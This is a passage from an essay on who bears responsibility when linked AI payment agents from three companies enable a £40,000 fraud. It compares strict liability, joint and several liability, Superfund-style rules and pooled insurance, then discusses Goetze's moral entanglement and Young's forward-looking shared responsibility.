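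The theorem may therefore be more useful as a warning to designers than as a defence for them. Suppose X's executives read it, calculate that their system is above the threshold and launch it anyway. They have knowingly chosen an arrangement in which they expect nobody inside the loop to be fully responsible, and can fairly be asked to justify that choice.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also note that the impossibility disappears if a whole group can count as the cause of an outcome. List would welcome this for a single company. But if a loop crosses several companies, someone would still have to decide which of them should pay.

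### What is owed when no one was at fault

Suppose X, Y and Z had taken every reasonable precaution and a fraudster had still succeeded. Nobody at the three companies would deserve blame, but the retailer would still have lost £40,000. The law has several ways to deal with such losses, and philosophers have proposed duties that go beyond payment.

An early example of strict liability is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he was liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. A similar rule for AI agents could make Z pay for fraudulent deposits whatever precautions it had taken. Z could then include the expected losses in its prices and would have a reason to look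 for better precautions. But the rule has to specify who is liable, and if that were only Z, Y would have little reason to improve its checks unless Z could recover some of the money from Y.

Joint and several liability is useful when several parties are liable and one can't pay. Suppose a court decides that X should bear 20 per cent of the retailer's £40,000 loss, Y 50 per cent and Z 30 per cent, but Y is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the retailer would recover £20,000. Under joint and several liability, it could recover the full amount from X or Z, which could then try to get contributions from the others. This moves the risk of Y's bankruptcy from the victim to Y's business partners, who were better placed to judge whether Y was reliable. The rule can be harsh on a company that played a small part. It also doesn't create liability, so it can't help a victim if the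 law requires fault and nobody was at fault.

Superfund, the American pollution law passed in 1980, combines the two rules. It covers the present owners and operators of a polluted site, those who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, companies that arranged for the disposal, and transporters that chose the site. They can be liable even if the dumping was legal and careful by the standards of the time. Each may have to pay for the whole cleanup unless it shows that its part of the harm is separable, and those who pay can seek contributions from the others.

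Hilbert wants to borrow from this law for AI supply chains, mainly because the victim wouldn't have to work out who in the chain caused the harm. A legislature could list in advance the roles that carry liability, such as developing an agent, deploying it and running the directory where other agents find it. But Superfund has led to long and expensive lawsuits over how much each party should contribute. Chemicals in the soil at least provide some evidence of who dumped them, whereas if X, Y and Z kept poor logs, they could argue for years over a deposit worth less than their lawyers' fees.

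Pooled insurance avoids most of these arguments. Since 1988, the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund supported by a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Payment companies could set up a similar fund. If their agents made a million payments a year and 50 of those payments each sent £40,000 to a fraudster, a charge of £2 per payment would cover the £2 million in losses. The pool would need to charge more to companies with worse records, so that careful companies didn't subsidise careless ones, and it should be able to recover money from any company that had ignored a known fault. Even then, the retailer might get its money back without learning what had happened.

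Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement addresses this last problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that computing professionals can have a duty to take responsibility for harm done by the systems they build, even if they are not to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar bond in the case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death than a passenger who saw it, and people would think less of him if he didn't. He might want to meet the family and do something for them. Similarly, the engineers who built Y's agent could owe the retailer an explanation and some help, because their work led to the loss.

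This explains why Y's staff would be wrong to respond only by pointing to their good record. But it is unclear how far the entanglement extends. Thousands of people may have contributed to the model that Y's agent uses, and the retailer hardly needs an apology from each of them. A junior engineer might also apologise sincerely while the company refuses to pay, which would make her a moral crumple zone. The duty should fall mainly on the people who can speak for the company and change its product.

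The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was more concerned with what people should do next. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she discusses injustices that many people help to produce by acting in ordinary, accepted ways. People who buy clothes made in sweatshops, for example, may not be to blame for the conditions there, but they take part in the process that produces them. Young argues that they share a responsibility to work with others to change that process. How much each person should do depends on their power to change it, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

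Her approach suits problems that no company can solve alone, such as the competitive pressure that Critch describes. X, Y and Z could agree on what "verified" means, share reports of fake suppliers and ask the government to require the same checks of their competitors. Even the retailer can help, because as a victim it has a strong interest in change and may know other retailers that have lost money in the same way.

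If responsibility looks only forward, people can put it off indefinitely, as Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book. If someone has a duty to help change an unjust process and does nothing, after a while she has failed in that duty, and it makes little sense to say that she is still not to blame. This seems right. X, Y and Z may have had no reason to meet before the first fraud, but if they meet afterwards and change nothing, the next retailer to lose a deposit can blame them for that.
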